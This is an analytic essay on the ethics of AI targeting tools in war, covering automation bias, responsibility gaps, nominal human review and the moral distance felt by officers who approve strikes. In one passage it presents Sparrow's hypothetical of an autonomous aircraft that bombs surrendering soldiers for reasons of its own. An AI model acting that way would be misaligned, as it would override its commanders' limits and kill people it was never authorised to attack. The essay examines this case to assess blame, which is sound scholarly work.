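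By both standards, a tool that nominates people for attack belongs with the weapon, because its developers built it to find people to attack and every name on its list could lead to a death. A military program that predicts when trucks will break down belongs with the car. The argument therefore applies to some technology that is not a weapon, but this does little to weaken its supporters' case, since they never claimed that target lists were harmless.

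Dombrovszki replies that the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters. This makes the difference in frequency much smaller. But the reply misses the point of the sociopath example, because Purves and colleagues object to the sociopath even though he kills only lawful targets. A better criticism is that neither purpose nor frequency affects whether a machine acts for reasons, since a driverless car that swerves into a pedestrian has no more moral understanding than a missile.

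Purves and colleagues partly accept this. They say that any AI should have to meet a high standard before it makes morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no system could meet it. A later paper by two of them, *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016), considers machine decisions outside war, including how to share out benefits and burdens. But a self-driving car makes the decision itself when it swerves, whereas a targeting tool decides only if its users let its output settle the matter.

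### The judgments an attack requires

Skerker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake. One who knows all the facts but weighs them wrongly makes a moral mistake, and one who judges correctly but reacts too slowly makes a practical mistake. Targeting tools mainly address empirical and practical mistakes, but an attack also requires moral judgments.

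| Question | What a tool can supply | What people still have to judge | How people can leave it to the tool or a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person a fighter? | A score, contacts, movements | Whether the evidence meets the legal test in his case | They have no evidence except the score |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | An estimate of who is in the building | Whether the attack is worth those deaths | They apply a fixed allowance |
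| Is there a less harmful way? | A ranking of weapons, times or places | Whether to wait, use another weapon or try to capture him | They consider only the options on the screen |
| Should the army attack him at all? | At most, a priority | Whether his death is necessary | They treat his place on the list as sufficient |

A tool can most easily replace human judgment about whether someone is a fighter, because the answer depends largely on patterns in data. But people decided who counted as a fighter in the examples used to train the tool.

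A tool can only inform the judgment about civilian harm. Skerker and colleagues describe proportionality as the rule that an attack may kill civilians only if their deaths are unavoidable and the military gain outweighs the harm to them. An estimate that 12 people are in a house is relevant to that comparison, but it doesn't measure the value of the military gain. A commander who applies a fixed allowance of civilian deaths is following a rule instead of making that judgment. McDowell's criticism then applies to the army's rule, even if the army uses no AI.

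A tool can help planners find a less harmful method, or it can narrow their search. Planners comparing weapons in Maven see speed on the screen but have to consider civilian harm separately. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems can undermine careful judgment through framing effects, in which the way options are presented changes what people choose. An officer who sees three ways to bomb a house, for example, may not think of waiting until the targeted man leaves it.

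Existing tools mostly do not address whether to attack a lawful target at all. The danger is that nobody considers that question, because a man's place on the target list makes attacking him seem the default.

### Forming a judgment and checking an output

An officer can review and approve a tool's recommendation without forming a judgment about the person it concerns. Suppose a man's phone has repeatedly been near rocket launch sites, and the tool gives him a high score. One officer considers what else could explain the pattern, looks for other evidence, and finds that the man repairs pumps on the farms where the rockets are launched. Another officer, given the same recommendation, sees a high score, an adult man and a real address, notices nothing strange, and approves.

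Plausibility is a poor test because a program can produce sensible answers for bad reasons. French describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. In 60 more photographs, the program called any animal a wolf if the background was snowy or light. Many of the graduate students who saw its results trusted it until they learned how it worked, although all had taken a machine learning course. An officer who only checks that names look plausible could overlook a similar flaw in a targeting tool.

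Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways reviewers fail. Some are negligent and don't look at contrary evidence within their reach. Others know about the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway, as American operators did in 2003 when they accepted the Patriot system's threat classifications despite signs that it was unreliable. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues think this second failure, which they call deference, compromises a person's duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

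An officer who has 20 seconds to review a target and no evidence beyond the system's output hasn't ignored anything he could have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if Lavender's users had no reasonable chance to verify its output, the wrongful killings resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not from automation bias. Telling the officer to think harder would achieve little. The army would have to give him more time and evidence, or stop treating his approval as a judgment.

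### Approving a lawful target for the wrong reason

If the tool is right and the man commands a rocket squad, whether the officer who merely checked the output acted for the right reason depends more on why he approved the attack than on how long he took.

The officer may have believed the tool and approved because he thought the man was a fighter who would kill people. That is a right reason, though his evidence for it was thin. Soldiers often have to rely on what others tell them, and a gunner who fires because an observer has reported tanks is still firing because of the tanks. If nobody had tested the tool properly, the officer was reckless, but unlike the sociopath he acted for a right reason.

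Another officer might approve the same name because his superiors count approvals, without caring whether the man is a fighter. If the two officers had learned that the man left the armed group years ago, the first would have refused, but the second would have approved anyway if he could get away with it. The second officer could have acted for moral reasons but didn't, so the argument of Purves and colleagues applies to his decision.

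The right-reasons argument could also apply to an officer who, without any software, spends a week on a man's file because he hates him and wants a legal pretext to kill him. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how carefully people review a tool's recommendations. It is a reason to worry about quotas and hatred, which a tool may make easier to act on by supplying a steady stream of names.

Two of the three philosophers have since conceded, with Skerker, that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them with machines. Skerker and colleagues therefore rely on the capacity to act for moral reasons rather than on actual motives. Both standards are hard to apply to targeting tools. If killers must actually act for the right reasons,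 many ordinary soldiers fail too. If the capacity is enough, every human approver meets the standard, even one who approves targets to fill a quota.

Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that armies should prefer machines that can't act for wrong reasons over regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for right ones. This defence of autonomous weapons doesn't extend to targeting tools, because a person still makes the decision. Software might stop an analyst from nominating a man as a target out of revenge, but an officer can still approve the strike out of revenge and cite the software's list as his reason.

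Dombrovszki thinks soldiers don't need the right intention as long as their commanders have it. A commander may well adopt a targeting tool to protect civilians, but that is a reason for using the tool in general. It doesn't establish that anyone had a good reason to kill a particular man.

A commander's judgment could be enough if it covered every target the tool might propose. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who makes a similar suggestion about autonomous weapons. She suggests that a conscientious officer can limit them to places where he knows what would make an attack permissible, so the machines needn't be sophisticated moral thinkers. This could work for a tool that finds warships in waters closed to civilian traffic, but it wouldn't work for one that lists men in a city, because no fact about the city makes everyone on the list a lawful target.

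### The case for the tools

Supporters of targeting tools can argue that software improves human judgment. Satellites, drones and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can review. Wood and colleagues describe how software can combine this material into a coherent picture, rank possible courses of action and draft summaries. The Israeli military says its tools reduce errors, though it gives no figures. A well-designed tool could also search for evidence against an attack that a tired analyst might miss, such as a sign that a building has become a school.

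People also judge badly without software. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which troops admitted to war crimes, and many didn't know what counted as one. The article uses this to argue that an autonomous weapon needs only to outperform the average soldier. For targeting tools, the relevant comparison is between the same staff with and without the tool, and no army has published such a comparison.

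Another argument for the tools is that they free people to concentrate on hard questions. A hypothetical team has 60 working hours a day and spends three hours collecting evidence about each target and one hour judging it. A new tool cuts the collecting to half an hour.

| How the team uses the tool (invented figures) | Judging time per target | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 hour | 15 |
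| Puts all the saved time into judgment | 3.5 hours | 15 |
| Keeps judgment the same and adds targets | 1 hour | 40 |
| Cuts judgment and adds more targets | 15 minutes | 80 |

The software is the same in the last three rows, and the commander chooses among them. The pressure for numbers that an Israeli officer described, and the tenfold increase in strikes credited to Maven, suggest that armies have used much of the gain to work faster. This doesn't prove that people spend less time judging each target, because armies can also add staff. But an army that claims its tools free people to think should be able to show that they spend more time thinking about each target.

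### What greater accuracy would change

An objection based on the poor judgment of today's tools might not last, since later tools may avoid their mistakes. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) challenges the claim that machines can never follow the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. A thought experiment in Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Few people would choose the soldier just because he has better reasons for his choices.

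Greater accuracy in an autonomous weapon reduces wrongful deaths but does not answer the argument about reasons, because nobody has a reason for killing the particular person the weapon finds. Greater accuracy in a targeting tool also makes the approver better able to know who the target is. A doctor who relies on a well-tested blood test knows that the patient has an infection and treats him for that reason. If a targeting tool were as reliable and as thoroughly tested, an officer could likewise know that a man was a fighter and act on that knowledge. Better AI could therefore answer much of the objection to targeting tools on factual questions.

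Moral questions differ from factual ones. If software declared that nine civilian deaths were acceptable, an officer could adopt the verdict because the software was usually right, without understanding why they would be. Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine and a person who accept the same number of deaths and then attack don't perform the same action, because only the person can appreciate what the lives are worth. An officer who just passes on the machine's verdict has that ability but hasn't used it. Armies can avoid this by having software report facts and alternatives and leaving the verdict to people.

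Accuracy also doesn't settle which mistakes are tolerable. French thinks it would be wrong to use a medical system that makes fewer errors overall than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of survival of one race or sex. Similarly, a targeting tool could make fewer mistakes than analysts but concentrate them on ambulance drivers, and someone would have to judge whether the lower total justified using it.

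## Whether a human approver closes the responsibility gap

Some mistakes by targeting tools will get past human reviewers and kill civilians, however accurate the tools become. According to the responsibility objection, a way of fighting is wrong if its wrongful killings typically leave nobody to blame. With a targeting tool, an officer must approve each recommended strike, so there is always somebody to question afterwards. Whether that officer deserves the blame depends on what they could have known and done.

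### Sparrow's argument

In Sparrow's example, the aircraft recognises that the soldiers want to surrender and bombs them anyway for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court could try for the aircraft's attack.

If the programmers were negligent, they are to blame. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk by using it. The aircraft also learns from experience, so it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

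The commander who sent the aircraft also accepted a risk. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target and remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this reasoning covers the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote but fails once a machine really chooses its own targets. The commander loses control as the machine makes more of the choice, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander.

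The last candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold it responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer that would move us as human suffering does. He doubts that machines will ever have this capacity. If they did, their deaths would matter as much as soldiers', and sending them to war in soldiers' place would have no moral benefit. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues, against Sparrow, that AI systems can be blameworthy.

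Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for the adults who send them to fully control, but too immature to be held responsible themselves. An army that uses either has two unjust options. If it blames nobody, it wrongs the victims and their relatives, who are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If it blames the commanding officer, it may punish someone for an act they could not control.

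### What changes when the system only recommends

A program that scores phone records has no aims of its own. Sparrow says that machines with little or no autonomy play only a causal part in an outcome, and that the person who put them in that position is responsible, if anyone is. So his original argument does not apply to a targeting tool.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further, arguing that even the commander in Sparrow's example is open to blame, because nothing would have happened if a human had not started the system. On this view, an officer who approves a strike would always be responsible for it. But causing a death is not enough to deserve blame. A driver who starts a car after a mechanic has secretly damaged the brakes also sets off the events that follow, but is not to blame for the crash.

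Sparrow himself doubted that human approval would always be enough. But in his example of a pilot who relies on an AI's friend-or-foe labels, the problem comes from the pilot's ignorance and would arise even if the AI had no autonomy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the two conditions philosophers usually name for blame. The person must have had enough control over the action and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John had control but did not know what the button did, so he seems to have an excuse. He loses it if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he threw away the gym's instruction booklet without reading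 it.

### Three officers and one mechanic

The man in the earlier example got a high score because he repairs pumps on farms where rockets are launched. This time an officer approves the attack, and the man dies. The officer might have been in any of three situations.

| | Careless officer | Overloaded officer | Careful officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Two hours | 20 seconds | Two hours |
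| Evidence available | Records and photographs of his work | A name, a sex and a score | Several files that all contain the same mistake |
| Freedom to refuse | Yes | Only by defying an order to accept the list | Yes |
| What the officer did | Approved without opening the file | Checked that the target was a man | Read everything and looked for other explanations |
| Who is mainly to blame | The officer | Those who set the procedure | Anyone who was careless earlier, or nobody |

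The careless officer did not know that the man was a mechanic, but that is no better an excuse than John's not having read the booklet. Some philosophers would object that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong, so an officer who sincerely thought the checks were pointless would have an excuse. That standard would also excuse most of the people we ordinarily blame, and many philosophers reject it for that reason. One of them, William FitzPatrick, thinks people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to find out and failed to because of a vice such as laziness or overconfidence.

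An army can make this dispute largely irrelevant by telling officers in training that the tool's target lists include civilians and that their job is to catch these errors. An officer who then skips the check knows that civilians might be killed, so the officer is responsible and no gap remains. Commanders who tolerated skipped checks share the blame.

The overloaded officer could not have discovered the mistake in 20 seconds, and had little control if refusing meant disobeying an order. The people who gave the order knew much more and had much more control. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, which the military disputes, commanders approved the general use of its lists after a sample check showed that about one name in ten was wrong. They didn't know which names were wrong, but they could foresee that their officers would approve attacks on people with no link to an armed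 group. Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blameworthy for it, but what the commanders could foresee would satisfy even a strict standard.

The overloaded officer may still deserve some blame. An officer who knows the error rate, and knows that checking a target's sex will not reveal an error, is risking another person's life. They could ask for more time or report the problem. How much blame they deserve depends on what would have happened to them if they had refused and on what they had been told. An officer whose superiors said that analysts had already verified every name has a much better excuse.

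Blame can be hard to trace upwards when many people designed the procedure. A developer might set a low threshold because the army has promised an hour of review per name. A commander might then cut the review to 20 seconds, believing the developer's list is reliable. Each decision looks reasonable to the person who made it, but together they lead to the mechanic's death. The blame then falls on whoever had the job of checking that the parts fitted together or, if nobody did, on those who put the system into use without assigning that job.

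The careful officer is the hardest case. Suppose the mechanic bought his phone second-hand from a fighter, and the intelligence service filed both men's records under one identity. The officer consulted intercepted calls, a map of movements and an informer's report that the phone's owner was a fighter, which had been true a year earlier. All of this evidence supported the tool's mistaken identification of the mechanic as a fighter.

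This officer is not to blame, but others may be. If the army knew that phones often change hands and that the tool ignored this, the people who adopted it were negligent. If they had tested the tool properly and taken reasonable steps to find such errors, the mechanic's death may be nobody's fault.

That is a real gap in blame, but it is not specific to AI, because an analyst without software could make the same mistake about the same phone. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident in war, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people they kill. The careful officer can also explain who decided to attack the mechanic and on what evidence, which nobody could do for an attack by Sparrow's aircraft.

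The number of blameless deaths is also a poor measure of how well an army behaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool lists 1,000 people, 50 of them civilians, and that careful review would catch 45 of those civilians. An army that approves every name kills 50 civilians, and its officers are to blame for at least 45 of the deaths. An army that checks carefully kills five, and there may be nobody to blame for any of them. The careful army may have the larger responsibility gap even though it clearly behaves better.

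### Whether opacity excuses everyone

The responsibility gap would be much wider if approvers were always excused when they didn't know the reasons for a system's recommendation. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* comes close to this view when it discusses recruiters in that position. It argues that we can't hold recruiters responsible for decisions if they were unaware of the possible moral implications, such as a hidden bias in the system.

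But a recruiter who is unaware of a particular bias can still know that there could be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alexander Guerrero's argument that people can be blameworthy for doing something they realise may well be wrong. An officer who can't see a tool's reasons knows that its output may be wrong, and so has reason to look for other evidence or refuse approval. Opacity excuses an officer only if they tried to find such evidence or had no chance to.

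In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) identifies a different problem that can remain even when it is clear whom to blame. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter uses software to rank applicants but doesn't know how it weighs work experience against other qualities. If she follows the ranking, her decision reflects priorities she never adopted, so it is less her own. Zeiser thinks this can happen even when software only provides information, because developers make value judgements when they choose data and categories.

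In the invented territory, for example, whoever chose the scoring tool's looser threshold decided that finding one more fighter was worth endangering about eight more civilians. An officer who approves names without knowing this carries out that person's value judgement.

An officer who approves targets from a decision-support tool applies a threshold that someone else set for listing people as targets. Soldiers also apply standards set by others when they follow rules of engagement, and this creates no responsibility gap if the commander who wrote the rules can defend them. There is a problem if an engineer chose the threshold as a technical setting and no commander considered what it meant. Armies could solve it by requiring a named commander to choose the threshold after seeing how many civilians the tool is likely to list at each setting.

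### Blame that falls on the approver

Sparrow also worried that an army would avoid the gap by blaming an officer who had no control. This is a greater danger with targeting tools than with autonomous weapons, because someone has always signed off on the strike. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

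Elish's examples are civilian. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, and a reading from another tank misled the operators. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled. The local police chief still said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

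These operators did make mistakes, and the safety driver may have been watching a programme on her phone. Elish also writes about how the public and the press assign blame, mostly in the United States, so her cases don't show what a military investigation would conclude. Operators aren't always blamed, either. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

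Her account of autopilots bears most directly on targeting tools. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. If the handover goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed. An army does something similar if it authorises a tool on condition that a human reviews its output. Every error that results in a strike then counts as a failure of review, however bad the tool's output was and however little time the reviewer had.

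Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines an extreme case in which a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. The operator is in the loop but has no time to judge anything. Simpson thinks a military could use such an operator to avoid corporate responsibility, and calls this exploitative.

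Careless, overloaded and careful officers all leave the same signature, so investigators need other records to tell them apart. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. For targeting, the log should also show how long the officer had, how many names were waiting and whether anyone had ordered the unit to accept the list. Without such a log, there may be a responsibility gap in practice even where somebody deserves the blame. The dispute over blame for Minab is hard to settle partly because no such records are public.

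### Whether armies create the gap themselves

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that institutions create any accountability gap through deliberate or negligent choices, and that AI doesn't create one by itself. His main worry is a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation steps let leaders feel that a process authorised the violence and that they did not choose it. He also warns that senior leaders can shift accountability to their subordinates by claiming ignorance of a system. Elish's crumple zone and Filler's car wash can therefore occur together, with the operator taking the blame that leaders avoid.

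Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable limitations and biases, operators for judging the context, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. Schulzke had already made a similar reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, which places responsibility for autonomous weapons within the military chain of command.

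This account is convincing for the overloaded officer's case, in which people chose the 20 seconds. It is less convincing for the careful officer's case, because an institution can take every reasonable precaution and still kill the wrong man. Filler compares AI to a ship whose captain is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy removes her anyway, because command is inseparable from responsibility. But removing her shows that she answers for the ship, not that she did anything wrong.

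Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general could do the same for a targeting tool. This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, and it would be fairer than blaming a junior officer who never agreed to take responsibility. It would not make the general guilty of an error nobody could have prevented, but it would give them a strong reason to test the tool.

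Simpson disagrees with Filler about the commander. He begins with a 2016 match in the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing. The move baffled commentators but later seemed to have decided the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military software to show it too, for example by recommending tanks where doctrine calls for infantry.

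A commander can't assess surprising advice on its merits when it contradicts the principles they would use to assess it. They can rely only on the system's general record, which is mainly the job of the people who tested and authorised the system to establish. So Simpson argues that a commander who uses the system as instructed deserves neither blame if the advice turns out badly nor praise if it succeeds, and that responsibility moves to those who authorise and regulate the system. He extends this to unsurprising advice, and thinks commanders have a duty to follow software that is known to produce better results. Filler, by contrast, says that a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

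Filler's position is better for target lists. Simpson writes about battle plans, where a brilliant recommendation may be one no human would have thought of. But whether a man belongs to an armed group is a question of fact that people can investigate. If a tool names a farm mechanic whom nobody suspected, the surprise is a reason to look for more evidence. Simpson's account fits better where there is no time to investigate, as with the drones approaching the ship, and where software has proved more reliable than people who do investigate.

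### Whether the objection fails against autonomous weapons too

If the responsibility objection fails even against autonomous weapons, there is no objection to carry over to decision-support tools. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, criticize Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They say that when children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible, along with the adults who helped him arm them. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent is negligent, like letting a learner driver drive alone.

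Sparrow could reply that negligence explains the blame only when using the weapon was negligent. If an army had tested a robot thoroughly and had good reason to trust it, the comparison with Kony would no longer help. Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths would then be nobody's fault, and compare them to deaths in a bridge collapse. A builder who used too much sand in the concrete is to blame for the collapse, but nobody is to blame if everyone met a reasonable standard and the bridge fell after rain that comes once in 300 years.

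They argue that such blameless deaths are acceptable in war if the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as technologically feasible. Nominal review of a targeting tool can fail the second condition. If careful officers would catch mistakes that the software misses, an army that gives them 20 seconds to review a target has not made the risk as low as it could, and the people who chose that procedure are to blame for the deaths that a proper review would have prevented.

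Simpson and Müller also care about how the risk is shared. They discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but multiplies it by five for the other million, and 11 die. Simpson and Müller think the second policy is objectionable despite the lower total, because it endangers some people for the sake of others. They defend autonomous weapons on the assumption that no civilian's risk would rise.

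That assumption may not hold for a scoring tool, because the tool can put people like the mechanic in more danger even if it kills fewer civilians overall. If an army knows this and uses the tool without protecting these people, their deaths are not blameless accidents like the bridge collapse, even when the officer who approved the strike did everything right.

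## Moral distance among the people who approve targets

An officer who approves a killing can be responsible for it without feeling responsible. This moral distance matters because the main defence of targeting tools is that a person approves every attack. If the work dulls that person's conscience, their approval provides much less protection than it could.

### Why approving a name may not feel like killing

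The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that many people who do great harm have ordinary moral standards. They would normally hold back because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards, but they can find ways to avoid doing so. Bandura called this moral disengagement and described eight forms of it, several of which fit the work of a targeting unit.

When many people share a task, each can see the harm as mostly someone else's doing, which Bandura called diffusion of responsibility. In a targeting unit, one person may choose the training examples, another check a name, and a third pick the bomb. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman described something similar in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), where he argued that modern bureaucracy was necessary but not sufficient for the Nazi genocide. Officials who drew up lists or train timetables were many steps away from the killing, and they judged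 themselves by how well they did their own task.

Bauman drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. When he was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the strongest shock, compared with 12 of 40 when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. When somebody else gave the shocks and the volunteer only helped with the procedure, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Some volunteers suspected a trick, so the figures may exaggerate people's obedience. An analyst who prepares a target file is in much the same position as the volunteers who only helped.

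A target list shows people as entries, which makes it easier to forget that they are people. In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, students set the strength of shocks for groups of strangers. They chose the strongest shocks for groups they had heard an assistant call animals, weaker ones for groups that nobody had described, and the weakest for groups the assistant had praised. A man listed only by name and score resembles a member of the undescribed groups, because nobody has insulted him but the reviewer knows nothing about him that might make them hesitate.

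A recommendation can also make it seem that the machine has already decided. Bandura used the term "displacement of responsibility" for people seeing their actions as the result of an authority's orders. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that a computer can take that authority's place if its users believe its judgment is better than theirs.

Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) is the best-known account of a man who used authority to excuse his actions. Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and said at his trial that he had obeyed orders. Arendt thought he never considered what he was doing from anyone else's point of view, though he was neither a monster nor a fool. She still held him responsible and supported his execution. Historians have since used recordings and notes from his years in Argentina to show that he was a committed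 Nazi, so he was probably a poor example of thoughtlessness. Her broader claim, that people can do great evil without much thought or hatred, could still be true.

Speed leaves little time to reflect. The psychologist Herbert Kelman, whom Renic and Schwarz discuss, called this part of the process routinisation. Once a task is routine, people make fewer real decisions, so they ask less often whether it is right and concentrate on doing it properly. They may also never learn what happened to the people affected. Bandura counted ignoring the consequences as another form of moral disengagement.

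These theories come from the study of massacres and genocide. Renic and Schwarz compare only how the work is organised, and they say explicitly that they don't regard the use of autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to either.

### What Israeli officers said about the work

One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said that everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly," he said, as quoted by TRT World. "And that made it easier." He may have meant that killing troubled him less, or that the software kept revenge out of the decision. His remark that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier supports the second reading.

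Another officer's remark is closer to what Kelman described. He said that even when the army called off an attack, he didn't care and immediately moved on to the next name. "Because of the system, the targets never end," he said, according to the Prindle Institute commentary.

The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target told +972 that he did "dozens" a day. Fifty reviews at that speed take about 17 minutes, and an eight-hour shift with no other duties would have allowed more than nine minutes for each. He may have had plenty of other work, but the number of targets alone doesn't explain his speed. He seems to have worked quickly because nobody expected a more thorough review.

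Intelligence veterans interviewed for the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* described mixed feelings. A reservist called David, whose surveillance unit began producing targets when the war started, said that the killing of hundreds of civilians to reach senior Hamas officials shocked some colleagues, but that "they compartmentalise their moral feelings". Others didn't care. Some people in his unit worked at technology companies in the morning and in command rooms in the afternoon. David came to find the deaths hard to accept and joined 41 other reservists in signing a letter refusing to serve.

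Avi, a veteran who helped organise an earlier refusal in 2014, said that reports of AI-generated lists reminded him of Arendt's book. He said technology "always makes it feel like you are disconnected from violence". His service began in 2000, so his remark is better evidence about intelligence work in general than about Lavender.

Some of the testimony doesn't fit the theory of moral distance. David said that soldiers celebrated strikes even when women and children died, which sounds more like anger or triumph than numbness. In *'NAZA'*, an article about their documentary of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe an officer who knew in hundreds of cases what was happening in a house before he cleared the attack, such as a man talking to his wife, a television playing or a baby crying. Asked why he went ahead, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." He knew his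 victims as people but approved the attacks because he understood what the army wanted.

The film draws on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That criticism applies less to their remarks about how their own work felt. But none of them can compare the war with one in which their unit did the same work without AI, so their remarks can't show how much of the feeling came from the software.

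### Whether the work wears down moral skill

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the damage lasts beyond a single hurried decision. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, she treats moral reasoning as a skill that people have to practise. She quotes the military ethicist David Whetham, who uses "ethical muscle memory" to mean that people find it easier to act rightly if they have already worked through similar problems. Staff who mostly accept recommendations get little of this practice, and Schwarz expects their ability to recognise a moral problem to waste away.

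She argues that screens make this worse. Designers often build interfaces to encourage action, as when a red symbol on a phone prompts its owner to open a message. Over time the owner comes to expect the symbol and be ready to respond. An officer who works through alerts all day might similarly come to see each one as something to clear.

One of her examples is the "ethical governor", software designed by the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam. It would compare a proposed attack by an armed robot with the laws of war and the army's rules, then show the operator whether firing was permitted. Two operators together could override it. Schwarz objects that the system might miss a fighter who was laying down his weapon, and would apply the army's limit on civilian deaths even if it was too high. She fears that operators would come to treat moral judgment as the software's job.

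In *Transcending weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Matthias Klaus applies the worry to decision-support software. He argues that virtues such as mercy need constant practice, just as tactical skills do. He also expects fast software to change what colleagues consider a normal pace, so an officer who wants to stop and check a result may face pressure or even bullying from other staff.

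All this is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Schwarz writes that researchers have not sufficiently studied how interfaces affect military users. In the Belgian experiment with cadets and officers, AI advice lowered participants' sense of responsibility only slightly. But that was a short simulation, and Schwarz's claim is about effects over years.

A tool could also give people more practice at moral judgment. An analyst who used to spend weeks preparing one target might now review a hundred and think hard about whether to attack each one. The skill should decline only if the review is nominal or the tool takes over the moral questions as well as the search for evidence. An army could test for a decline by giving staff a set of invented files before they start using a tool and a similar set a year later. Some files would contain a reason to spare a lawful target, such as children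 who had just arrived at the target's house. If fewer people noticed the reason after a year, and similar staff without the tool showed no decline, Schwarz's worry would have good support.

### Hot and cold violence

Arkin worries instead that soldiers commit atrocities out of anger, fear or a desire for revenge, and he argues a machine would have none of these motives. According to the writer Paul Scharre's summary, quoted in Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), Arkin thinks engineers could program autonomous weapons never to break the laws of war.

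Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes many atrocities, but argue that some of the worst killing has been systematic and unemotional. Their example from the Vietnam War is the American "body count". The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to manage the war with statistics, and his officials assumed that enough enemy deaths would bring victory. This pressured units to report many kills, and soldiers often treated anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, said the system gave soldiers an incentive to kill and ruined their values.

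They see a similar decline in the American drone programme. Officials first justified strikes as a way of killing confirmed senior terrorists, but the standard fell as strikes became routine. An intelligence source said that analysts who followed a man for long enough stopped using his name and called him a "selector", a term for an identifier such as a phone number. Barack Obama, who oversaw much of the programme as president, later said that using drones had become too easy and he had to remind people it wasn't "target practice".

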